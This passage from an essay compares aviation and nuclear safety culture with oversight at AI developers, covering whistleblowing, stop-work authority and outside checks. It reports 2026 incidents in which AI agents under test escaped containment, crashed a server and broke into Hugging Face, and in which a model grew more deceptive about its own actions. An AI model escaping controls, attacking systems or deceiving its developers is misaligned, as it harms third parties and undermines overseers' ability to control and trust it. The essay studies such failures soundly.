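California's SB 53 bars AI developers from retaliating against certain employees who tell the authorities about a violation of the act or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the violation or danger exists. The largest developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and update the employee monthly on the investigation.

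The definition of a covered employee includes only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains test environments may or may not qualify, and would probably want to know before reporting a problem. Other California laws protect employees who report illegal conduct more generally, but a dangerous AI experiment may be legal.

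The second ground for reporting also covers breaches of a developer's own safety framework, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. An employee who reports such a breach does not also have to show that a catastrophe was likely. But a developer that promises less in its framework reduces what its staff can report on this ground.

Whistleblower protection and just culture also deal with different fears. SB 53 mainly helps people who report what their company is doing wrong, whereas ASRS also helps pilots who report their own mistakes. Under SB 53, a developer may not punish an engineer for making a protected report, but it is much less clear that the engineer would be safe from discipline for the wrong setting the report describes. Among the documents discussed here, only the aviation rules clearly answer that question.

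### The Future of Life Institute's scores

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, tried to measure the quality of these policies. It collected evidence until 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Its staff scored each company from 0 to 10 on 29 items in five groups. They took most of the items from international standards on whistleblowing and added some specific to AI. They gave a zero where they found no information.

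| Group of items | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and who may use them | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Investigation | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Checks on the system itself | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| AI-specific provisions | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 |

xAI scored 1.0, Alibaba and Mistral 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai zero. The ranking of the top three means little. The five groups count equally, so the four AI-specific items carry as much weight as the eight on reporting channels. Without them, OpenAI would come first.

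Companies score well for opening a channel and badly for what happens after someone uses it. Only OpenAI scored for acknowledging a report within seven days. No company scored anything for measuring whether its system works, for example by tracking how long investigations take or how satisfied reporters are. Aviation's experience suggests this is a serious gap, because Reason lists rapid and useful feedback among the five things a reporting system needs. Some of the zeros may reflect secrecy rather than neglect, since a company could track all this without publishing it.

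None of the 29 items covers whether a company protects people who report their own mistakes. The closest item is about honest mistakes in the report itself. A company could therefore get full marks without having a just culture in Reason's sense.

Seven outside experts graded the companies' overall governance using this evidence and how the companies had treated people who speak up. They gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C− and Meta a D+. Reviewers thought the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba were inconsistent with their policies. They criticized Meta most sharply, which had obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that stops a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her memoir. She faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. The institute also listed an engineer's claim that Google dismissed him for protesting against its military work for Israel,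 which Google disputes. It also listed OpenAI's dismissal of an executive who had opposed an erotica feature in ChatGPT. OpenAI gave an unrelated reason for the dismissal.

These cases are weaker evidence about AI safety than the grades suggest. Several are unresolved or contested, and in one of Google's cases a tribunal had dismissed all the claims. Hardly any involve an engineer who reported a dangerous model. Still, employees watch how their company treats critics of any kind, and someone deciding whether to report a failed test is unlikely to check which topics the policy covers.

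The institute found no public cases of retaliation at Anthropic, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. That could mean these companies treat critics well, or that their critics have kept quiet. The institute's standard for good practice includes an anonymous survey in which at least 70 per cent of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Such a survey would help show which explanation is right. The institute acknowledges that its methods may undervalue safety culture because culture is hard to measure.

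### Breaches and near misses

The two industries differ mainly in how they handle small failures. Aviation pools reports of near misses from many companies, so airlines can learn from each other's mistakes. AI developers' reporting channels mostly handle suspected breaches of a company's own policy, and the results usually stay inside the company.

| Scheme | Who reports | What they report | Who learns from it |
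|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Anyone in aviation | Mistakes, near misses and hazards | The whole industry, through alerts and a public database |
| EU Regulation 376/2014 | Aviation staff and their employers | Significant events, and others voluntarily | The employer and authorities across Europe |
| Anthropic's RSP channel | Staff, and apparently some research partners | Suspected breaches of the RSP | Those who handle the report and the board |
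| SB 53's whistleblower rules | Staff who manage the most serious risks | Catastrophic dangers and violations of the act | The authorities or the developer |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Member companies | Vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities | Other members |

AI developers have come closest to pooling safety and security information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In 2025 the Forum announced an agreement to share information about flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, attempts to gain unauthorised access, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. In February 2026 it reported that members had shared such information, but according to the Future of Life Institute it did not disclose which companies had done so or what kinds of incident were involved.

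The agreement is useful, but it might not cover a tired engineer choosing a wrong setting. Companies decide what to share, so the engineer's managers would have to agree to pass the report on. United's pilots had a similar arrangement before the TWA crash. Their employer knew about the near miss and told only the people it chose.

Governments are also starting to collect reports. Under SB 53, developers must report critical safety incidents to California within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act sets a limit of 72 hours. The EU's code of practice allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident's severity. California must publish an anonymised annual summary from 2027, which might eventually help companies learn from one another.

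Most of these rules apply only after serious harm. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require death, injury or a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without injuring anyone, so even that attack would count only if it met the fourth definition. A safeguard that was off for an hour while nothing happened would not count.

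The lack of a common pool of reports may already have done harm. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all disclosed in 2026 that models had reached beyond their test environments. If the first company to have a near miss of this kind had described it to the others, they might have checked their own restrictions sooner. Nobody can say whether this would have prevented anything, because the weaknesses may have been different. The nuclear industry has a worse record. Reason quotes the Soviet engineer Medvedev, who wrote that for 35 years nuclear power stations did not tell each other about their accidents, so nobody could learn from them.

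An AI version of ASRS would face problems that NASA does not have. There are only a few frontier AI developers, and their systems are distinctive, so readers could often guess which company a report came from even if it was not named. Inside a company, only two or three people may know about an experiment. A published report of a weakness could also help someone exploit it. A neutral body could reduce some of these problems by keeping the full reports confidential and publishing only the general lesson, such as a warning that automatic shutdowns never tested with a live model had failed.

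British Airways depended less on crews to report their own mistakes because it scanned its aircraft's flight recorders for events outside safe limits. If an event was serious, a representative of the pilots' union discussed it with the crew without identifying them to managers. AI developers could search their computer logs for times when safeguards were briefly off and have someone outside the management line ask what happened. This would catch mistakes that nobody had noticed or wanted to admit, but staff would probably regard it as surveillance unless the company had first promised not to punish honest errors.

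## Who can stop unsafe work, inside the company and outside it

A report of danger prevents an accident only if somebody stops or changes the work. The night before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, engineers who feared that its booster seals would fail recommended against launching. The people in charge discussed the objection at length and launched anyway.

### The Challenger launch decision

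The shuttle's two boosters were built in sections, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the burning gas inside. Forecasters expected a freezing night in Florida, and engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, thought cold rubber might be too stiff to seal the joints in time. In a teleconference on the evening of 27 January, they recommended against launching unless the rings were at 53°F (12°C) or warmer, the temperature on the coldest earlier flight. They expected about 29°F the next morning.

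NASA's managers objected to Thiokol's advice not to launch. One said it appalled him, though he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Another asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's staff then left the call to talk among themselves. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued their case again and stopped when they saw they were not persuading the managers. A senior manager told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers agreed to recommend a launch. When the teleconference resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anybody disagreed, and nobody spoke. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation, so another manager signed it. The launch went ahead, and all seven people on board died.

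The engineers could object to the launch but could not stop it. Boisjoly later told the presidential commission that engineers normally had to show that it was safe to fly, but that night they had to show that it was not. They were unable to do so. Their charts included a damaged ring from a flight at 75°F, so a manager could reasonably doubt that cold was the problem. The commission later counted the undamaged flights too, which nobody had done that evening. Three of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer had damaged rings, as did all four flights at 63°F or colder. With those figures the engineers might have won the argument, but they had only a few hours to prepare.

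Thiokol's engineers had good reason to worry but no proof, which is probably usual for people who notice a danger early. Stop-work authority is meant for people in this position. It is a recognised power to halt an operation on safety grounds without first convincing those who disagree.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) treats Challenger as the classic failure to combine knowledge of risks scattered across an organisation. That account fits the final launch decision, because the officials with authority over it never heard about the dispute. It fits the teleconference less well, because the people who knew most about the seals took part.

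### Normalization of deviance

Diane Vaughan studied the history of the seals to learn why competent managers found the warning so unconvincing. The designers had expected that hot gas would never reach the rings, but on the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, it eroded one. Engineers calculated that a ring could lose considerably more rubber and still seal, and they accepted the risk. After the cold launch of January 1985, they found that gas had blown past the first ring in two joints, and they reasoned that the second ring would hold. That spring, a first ring failed to seal at all, and gas damaged the second. NASA then made the seals a formal reason not to launch, but a manager waived this constraint before every later flight, including Challenger's last.

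Vaughan found the same sequence each time. Engineers saw a sign of danger, officially recognised that the risk had grown, reviewed the evidence, officially accepted the risk and launched again. The safe return became evidence in the next review. Through this normalization of deviance, the standard slipped from no damage to damage within a calculated margin, and then to reliance on the backup, without anyone thinking they were being reckless.

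Her account and the presidential commission's lead to different remedies. If managers knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule, the threat of punishment might deter future managers. But people who sincerely believe a risk is acceptable have no reason to fear punishment for taking it. They need a limit set before the exceptions began, which they cannot waive themselves.

### How a nuclear plant stops

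The licence of an American nuclear reactor includes technical specifications, which list the equipment that must be working and what staff must do when it is not. For example, if one of a plant's two emergency diesel generators fails, a typical specification gives staff 72 hours to repair it. If they miss that deadline, they have six hours to stop the chain reaction and 36 hours to get the reactor cold. Nobody needs to prove that the missing generator would cause an accident, because engineers set the limit years earlier, when there was no pressure to keep producing electricity. A manager who thinks the limit is too strict can ask the regulator, the NRC, for an exception, but has to make the case for continuing to operate.

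A limit is useful only if it can be measured and enforced. Chernobyl had a written minimum for the number of control rods in the core, but the operators could not quickly check the current number, and the reactor did not shut down automatically when the number fell below the minimum.

Written limits also cover only what somebody foresaw. For everything else, a licensed operator in the control room has the authority to shut down the reactor, without asking a manager first, if they believe its safety is in jeopardy. Restarting is deliberately much harder, since the plant has to establish what happened and senior staff have to approve.

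Stop-work rules also let maintenance crews and contractors halt a job if the equipment does not match the procedure's description. The job resumes once a supervisor has resolved the question. Under the NRC and the nuclear industry's shared description of a healthy safety culture, people must show that an action is safe before they proceed, whereas Thiokol's managers required engineers to show that launching Challenger was unsafe.

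Some of these stops will be mistakes. Shutting down a 1,000-megawatt reactor for a day loses 24,000 megawatt-hours, worth about $1 million at $40 each. If a severe accident would cost $100 billion, a one-day shutdown is worth the money when it removes more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident, so a sensible company should accept many false alarms. The company, sometimes along with its customers, pays for them instead of the operator, and US law forbids employers to punish staff for raising safety concerns. The protection is imperfect, because a needless shutdown does some damage to the plant's record. The NRC includes shutdowns that operators order by hand in its count of unplanned shutdowns, and a plant with more than three in 7,000 hours of operation gets extra scrutiny.

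### The powers behind the plant

An operator who wants to shut down a reactor can also point to people outside the company who would object if it kept running. The NRC can suspend a plant's licence or order it to shut down at once, and it keeps at least two resident inspectors at nearly every site. In March 1987 the NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping in the control room. The plant stayed shut for two years.

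A regulator can hesitate for the same reasons as a manager. In 2001, before anyone knew about the hole in the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse, the NRC suspected that the plant had cracked tubes and drafted an order to shut it down by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its spring refuelling, and the two sides settled on February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had come to require absolute proof of a safety problem before it would close a plant, when it should have asked whether it still had reasonable assurance that the plant was safe. The NRC had the most power to stop the work, but it had reversed the burden of proof, as had happened at Thiokol.

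The IAEA cannot close a nuclear plant. At a government's invitation, it sends a review team for about three weeks, largely experienced staff from other countries' plants. The team makes recommendations and returns later to see what the plant has done about them, but any enforcement is up to the national regulator.

The American nuclear industry's own private inspections are stricter than that. Nuclear companies founded INPO, their safety body, in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. About every two years, an INPO team that includes staff from other companies spends two weeks at each plant and grades it. INPO does not publish the grades, but chief executives have learned one another's at their annual meeting. The companies also jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires its members to belong to INPO and considers their grades when it sets premiums.

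American nuclear companies invited competitors to look for their faults, which companies do not usually do. The political scientist Joseph Rees explained why in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The accident at Three Mile Island happened at one company's plant, but it turned the public, regulators and investors against the whole industry. Executives concluded that the worst-run plant in the country could put them all out of business, so its faults were their problem too. The law strengthens this incentive, because the owner of every American reactor may have to contribute more than $100 million in compensation after a major accident at any one of them.

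Peach Bottom was the main test of this system. INPO had criticised the plant for years, and the company had done too little in response. After the NRC closed the plant, INPO's president wrote to tell the company that it had embarrassed the industry, other executives added pressure, and the company replaced its top managers. Rees thought that INPO's influence depended on the NRC in the background, and the order of events supports him, because peer pressure changed the company's management only after the NRC had stopped the reactors.

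American electricity companies mostly had regional monopolies in those years, so a company could admit a weakness to its peers without losing customers to them.

### Who can stop work at an AI developer

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide together whether to go ahead with a model, and the company's policy does not specify what happens if they disagree. Anthropic's firmest promise to delay applies only when it has or will soon have a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In other cases, it would "strongly consider" a pause.

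At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee ranks above the Safety Advisory Group and the company's leaders. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group tries to recommend actions that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk. That is reasonable for a repair, but it means the group should recommend stopping work entirely only as a last resort.

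The power of OpenAI's safety committee rests on more than company policy, because the attorneys general of Delaware and California made OpenAI accept conditions when it reorganised in October 2025. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company. It can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. When directors of the business decide on safety, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The committee has four members. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press that it deals with everything from weapons to chatbots that harm people's mental health (Fortune, 2025).

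Kolter has testified that the committee twice formally asked for a delay, and that its requests for more data caused other delays. He said nobody at the company resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against the reorganisation, credits the committee for this but points out that nobody has said when or why it acted. The coalition also found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. Every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the board of the business, so the committee's other members oversee decisions they share responsibility for.

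The right to overrule a chief executive can also be hard to use. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, though not over a particular model. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors were leaving the board. According to the Future of Life Institute, it is unclear who could order a halt at Google DeepMind.

### The stops of 2026

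OpenAI's staff passed up a chance to stop testing the agents before they attacked Hugging Face. According to Not For Private Gain, drawing on the company's disclosures, people responding to suspicious activity traced it to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents then broke into Hugging Face.

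The responders seem to have asked whether they had to stop, whereas a nuclear operator would have had to ask whether anyone had shown that continuing was safe.

In Vaughan's account of the normalization of deviance, engineers understood each warning, recorded it and decided to accept it. At OpenAI, a team saw agents exchanging messages on an improvised board as early as May but did not grasp what this meant, so it missed the signal rather than getting used to it. One employee's remark that related incidents had "been happening for a while" could suggest normalization. The repair and restart in July look more like Vaughan's pattern, though one such episode is much less evidence than she had.

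Between July and September the two companies then stopped or held back work several times:

| What stopped | Immediate reason | Published rule behind it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July: research runs of frontier models that could execute code or reach the internet | The attack on Hugging Face | None cited |
| OpenAI, from 7 August: work on the unreleased model Astra that did not meet new security requirements | Astra might have "Critical" hacking ability | Preparedness Framework |
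| OpenAI, August: two weeks of training on models meant for release, and its largest planned run | Both of the above | Preparedness Framework, in part |
| Anthropic, summer: several weeks of training on unreleased models | Two incidents, one of them in a British government test | None in its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| OpenAI, late September: training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Another escape from a test environment | None cited |
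| OpenAI, 28 September: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results on safety tests | None cited |

The August pauses have the clearest rule. The Preparedness Framework requires extra safeguards during development for any model with Critical ability in a dangerous field. In hacking, a model has Critical ability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that staff concluded on the evening of 6 August that they could not rule out this level of ability. The company announced the restrictions the next day, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) confirms that the framework required a slowdown. OpenAI acted on a possibility before anyone had proved it, which is the approach Thiokol's engineers had wanted.

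It was also the first time OpenAI had paused development for safety reasons, according to Fortune (2026). The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) presents the attack and Astra together as the reasons for urgency. Both accounts may be true, but if the attack was the real cause, the written threshold may have added little.

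The rule was also incomplete. OpenAI had said in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level, but it had not. Staff therefore knew that they needed stronger safeguards but had no list of which ones would be enough. The company wrote new requirements, judged for itself when it had met them, and restarted its largest run on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published four days later, confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level. FirstEnergy, by contrast, needed the NRC's permission to restart Davis-Besse, which took two years to get.

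By contrast, Anthropic said publicly on 14 August that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But about two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused some training for several weeks, Fortune reported (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic deserves credit for the pause, but a company that pauses voluntarily can also choose to continue.

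OpenAI's August statements contain one rule that resembles a nuclear operating limit. If the company's monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so the burden of proof is on those who want to continue.

The rule was soon tested on 20 September, when OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the alarm came within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but that the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. If this was an alarm of the most serious kind, staff should have stopped the run about two hours earlier. The person who acknowledged the alarm may have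 assumed that the automatic shutdown had worked, or may have been looking for someone senior enough to approve a stop. Engineers can fix the first problem by making the run's status visible. The second would mean that the person on duty lacked in practice the authority they had in writing.

OpenAI's decision on 28 September to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra rested on judgement. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The model had become more persistent at its tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model had also become more deceptive about its own actions. NPR calls the decision a delay, while PYMNTS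 calls it a cancellation. OpenAI has not published the standard it applied, so outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short.

It is harder to say who decided. OpenAI's August statements name no person or committee. Jain explained the September decision but may not have made it, and Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the board's committee had any part in the events before the July attack. Anthropic's policy points to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. This matters because an engineer who wants a run stopped at night needs to know who has the authority to stop it.

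The companies bear the considerable cost of a mistaken stop. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays", and its new monitoring alone uses about a fifth as much computing power as the models it monitors. Both companies' policies also allow for competition, whereas a nuclear reactor's operating limits don't depend on what other plants do. Anthropic's promise to delay applies mainly when it is ahead. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that it says so publicly, keeps its own protection stronger than the competitor's and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

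### Outside checks on AI developers

Outside reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports have no power to stop the company's work, but they can embarrass it by publishing whatever they like, including complaints about how it treated them, as long as they protect confidential information. They receive a report within a week of when the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust do, after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it, so the company may already have acted on it by the time they comment. Anthropic hopes the review will eventually be finished before the board and the Trust see the report, which would let the reviewers influence a decision.

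Organisations that test models before release depend even more on the developer's consent. OpenAI brings them in when it decides that a model needs deeper testing and a suitable tester is available. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that such work is usually done under private contracts, and that developers can substantially influence its timing, its scope and whether the results are published.

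Brundage and colleagues propose audits in which independent experts would check a company's safety claims against non-public evidence, including training processes, records of decisions and interviews with staff. The audits would cover the whole organisation, including models it uses only internally. They define four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and they want the leading companies to reach the second soon. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that. Auditors would periodically make a thorough assessment of slow-changing matters such as safety culture, and would carry out an extra review after a serious incident.

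That last provision is important because an annual audit could easily have missed the whole sequence, which took barely two months from the first messages on the agents' improvised board to the attack on Hugging Face.

Brundage and colleagues also want a body that supervises the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. That body would discipline lax auditors, but it would not stop a developer. Pressure on developers would have to come from insurers that required an audit or governments that refused to buy from a company without one. Insurance gives INPO's grades some of their force in the same way. In September 2026, 22 scientists and other experts, including senior figures at Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, called on policymakers to place auditors inside frontier AI companies, an arrangement closer to the NRC's resident inspectors.

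Voluntary peer inspection would be harder to arrange among AI developers than it was among nuclear companies. AI developers share a reputation, and the incidents of 2026 put all of them under pressure, so Rees's argument partly applies. But they compete for the same customers, and they have no equivalent of the American compensation scheme to make one developer pay for another's accident. Agreements between competitors also carry a legal risk. According to TechSpot, Altman's support for Dario Amodei's call to slow down has already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

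Of these outside checks, only those backed by law can compel a company to do anything. The European Commission has the strongest powers and can have a model withdrawn from the European market. But it can do this only once a model is on the market, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested. The attorneys general of Delaware and California can hold OpenAI to the conditions of its reorganisation, including the committee's power to halt a release, but they would first have to find out that the company had broken a condition.

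California can fine a developer for breaking its published framework but cannot shut down a training run. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet the Californian and European rules. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach, with some practices that go beyond the law. Not For Private Gain compared the two frameworks and found that the newer one omits the commitment to stop development at the Critical level. If that is right, OpenAI could probably break the rule behind the August pauses without paying a fine.

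## Whether safety culture shifts the burden onto individual staff

Published rules don't cover every danger at an AI developer, so safety also depends on staff noticing problems and objecting, which high-hazard industries treat as part of safety culture. Some sociologists think this is unfair to staff, because it makes the people with the least power responsible for risks that others chose to take.

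### Duties with no end

INSAG's texts give these critics some support. In its 1991 report for the IAEA, INSAG wrote that, apart from acts of God, any problem at a nuclear plant originates in some way in human error, and that individuals therefore "carry heavy responsibility". Beyond following procedures, staff were to work "with alertness, due thought and full knowledge" and to ask themselves questions before any safety-related task, such as what could go wrong.

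An operator can never finish thinking about what could go wrong, whereas she can complete a task such as recording a temperature every hour and use the log to prove it. After an accident, an investigator can always conclude that she did not question enough, because she did not act on the possibility that led to it.

INSAG also wanted companies to consider attitudes to safety when selecting and promoting staff. An assessor can talk to an operator about her attitude in an afternoon, but finding out whether the maintenance budget was too small may take months and need the help of the people who set it. Investigators who look for bad attitudes will therefore tend to find them among the staff closest to the accident, and may never examine the budget or the deadline.

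### Silbey's argument

In *Taming Prometheus*, Silbey (2009) treats talk of safety culture as a way of allocating responsibility. In her account, industrial societies began moving responsibility for accidents away from individuals in the nineteenth century. Workers' compensation, insurance, trade unions, regulators and lawsuits spread the costs and gave large organisations a reason to prevent accidents. Fire insurers, for example, set up a laboratory to test electrical equipment.

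Silbey argues that from the 1980s governments dismantled much of this system in favour of markets and individual choice, and that talk of safety culture spread in the same period. She borrows the word "responsibilization" for policies that encourage people to take responsibility for their own actions and leave them with the consequences. She claims only that deregulation and talk of safety culture suit each other, not that either caused the other or that advocates of safety culture wanted deregulation.

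The timing is weak evidence, because the major accidents of the 1980s could also explain why people wrote more about safety culture. The nuclear industry also fits the history badly, because the term came out of an accident in the Soviet Union, which had no free market, and because INSAG wanted governments to give regulators enough staff, money and power.

Silbey's criticism of the research does not depend on the history. She finds three ideas of culture in it:

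- Many researchers treat culture as a set of attitudes that cause safe or unsafe behaviour, and measure it by asking individuals what they think.
- Others treat it as something a company can engineer, through training, backup systems and letting the people on the spot make decisions.
- Sociologists and anthropologists tend to see culture as the product of everything people do together, including their quarrels. On this view, which Silbey shares, nobody can reliably steer it.

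If attitudes cause accidents, the obvious remedy is to improve attitudes, and companies usually start with their workers'. Silbey quotes a definition of safety culture by Zhang and colleagues that includes how far people will "commit to personal responsibility for safety".

She found hardly any mention of power, conflict or inequality in the literature that promotes safety culture. Advocates of safety culture know that managers have more authority and want them to use it to change the organisation, but pay little attention to how the same hierarchy keeps information from moving upwards. Junior staff often know about a hazard but cannot persuade anyone senior that they are right, and telling them to speak up does not help much if nobody has to listen.

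Silbey's examples are less one-sided than her argument. After the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, the company named worker fatigue as a root cause. The independent panel used the phrase "safety culture" more than 390 times in about 150 pages, but it blamed the fatigue on managers who relied on routine overtime instead of hiring more people, and it held the company's board responsible for safety. Silbey credits the panel for this. She criticizes the judge who investigated the Clapham Junction rail crash for aiming his recommendations at labourers instead of management, but the recommendations she quotes call for better recruitment and training and an end to excessive overtime, all of which managers control.

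Investigators can evidently use the term "safety culture" to move responsibility up the hierarchy as well as down. Silbey concludes that it often does neither, and leaves responsibility in a "cultural ether, everywhere or nowhere". She adds that when this explains nothing, people can always blame operator error.

### Workers who watch themselves

Henriqson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with ideas from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who studied how institutions get people to control themselves. They found three claims that recur in guidance from nuclear power, aviation and health care: safety is the core value, managers must be committed to it, and workers must be committed to it. They argue that talking about safety in this way has four effects:

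- *It hides conflict.* If everyone is supposed to share the same values, a clash between safety and output looks like somebody's bad attitude, when it may really be a choice about time or money.
- *It disciplines workers.* Audits, surveys and supervision remind people that someone may be watching. They start to watch themselves, which is cheaper than punishing them.
- *It ranks organisations.* Regulators and consultants place companies on scales of cultural maturity, and companies collect documents to show that they deserve a high place.
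- *It ties individuals to the ranking.* Responsibility passes from the state to companies and from companies to workers, who come to see it as part of who they are.

Henriqson and colleagues are suspicious even of empowerment. They argue that workers whom a company "empowers" acquire a moral duty to take part, must do so in the way the company approves, and are then held responsible for the result.

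Most of their evidence consists of guidance documents chosen as illustrations, so it cannot show how common these effects are. They also cite some fieldwork. On North Sea oil installations, Collinson found that linking safety to performance assessments often led supervisors to blame and penalise individuals, although the company officially favoured open communication. Richter and Koch described managers who stressed machining time and waste on some occasions and safety on others. Workers who hear both messages have to guess which takes priority, and may get into trouble whichever they follow.

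The theory also fits opposite outcomes. Under this theory, a company that punishes a worker is disciplining her, and if it doesn't punish her, she has learned to discipline herself. If she joins the safety committee, the company has recruited her. Critics of safety culture complain that no finding could count against the concept, and the same is true of much of this analysis.

The claim that safety culture hides conflict between safety and other goals is only half right. INSAG and the NRC both acknowledged the conflict and said that safety should come first. They did not say how long a delay a team leader may impose, or whose budget pays for it. A general statement of priorities leaves those questions to the people present, and usually the most senior of them decides.

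### The case against

INSAG put the main burden on management. It wrote that safety culture "flows down from actions by the senior management", so anyone judging an organisation should start with corporate policy. It also counted workloads among the conditions managers must get right.

INSAG expected written procedures to clarify the answers beforehand, even to the open-ended questions, when a task was new and unusual and had important consequences for safety. At a plant that followed the whole report, an operator would rarely have to answer "What can go wrong?" alone.

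Some of the managers' duties are vague too, such as providing "adequate" resources. But managers can make that duty precise by deciding how many people a job needs, while an operator who thinks there are too few can only ask for more.

A just culture also limits the blame placed on individual staff. Under James Reason's substitution test, a worker who did what a similarly qualified colleague would have done is probably blameless, even if a more imaginative person might have foreseen the accident. The test works only if the people applying it can set aside what they learned after the accident.

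The most practical reply is that rules cannot cover every situation. Silbey herself writes that organisations often recover from near disasters because workers improvise instead of following procedure. When judgement is needed, the person closest to the work will often have to use it. Asking for that judgement also gives workers some defence if they get it wrong, since an operator who shuts down a reactor unnecessarily can at least say that the company told her to put safety first.

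If a company lets anyone object and stop the work, it can blame staff after an accident for not doing so. A critic could blame the Challenger engineers for their final silence in this way, although they had already argued against the launch and been overruled.

These replies show that safety culture need not shift the burden onto individuals, but not that companies avoid doing so in practice. A company can adopt INSAG's passage on the questioning attitude and ignore the one on workloads, which costs more to follow. The critics' best point is therefore their prediction that a company under pressure will adopt the cheaper parts of the list first.

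### Culture at AI developers

Kroll and colleagues apply Silbey's criticism to AI. They warn engineers not to treat culture like an operating system to be installed, because it grows out of an organisation's history and how power is distributed within it. Culture can make it acceptable for a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but whether the junior pilot succeeds depends on whether the organisation has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a larger one. In their view, permission to raise a concern changes little unless the organisation has agreed in advance to treat such concerns as decisive.

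They are also sceptical about appointing official critics. In experiments on team decisions, a person assigned to play devil's advocate had limited effect when the others saw the dissent as a formality. A critic needs independence, access to information, protection and some influence over the decision.

Kroll and colleagues separately accuse AI developers of "laundering responsibility for safety" to front-line developers and to users. Their criticism concerns technical methods, such as training models to behave well, testing them for known faults and adding filters, rather than safety culture. They argue that these methods treat safety as a property of the model and neglect the organisation around it, so the person nearest to a failure takes the blame.

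Kroll and colleagues' clearest example is from 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. The safety driver was charged with negligent homicide, although the automated system had also failed to recognise the pedestrian. People who only supervise a machine tend to lose concentration, so the driver was a poor safeguard from the start. Kroll and colleagues use Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for someone in this position, who absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

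The example is more convincing than the general charge. A filter that works lightens the burden on staff because it leaves them with less to notice. The problem arises when a company relies on a tired employee to catch whatever the filter misses. An engineer who supervises thousands of AI agents could easily end up in the same position as the Uber driver.

### When safety is everyone's job

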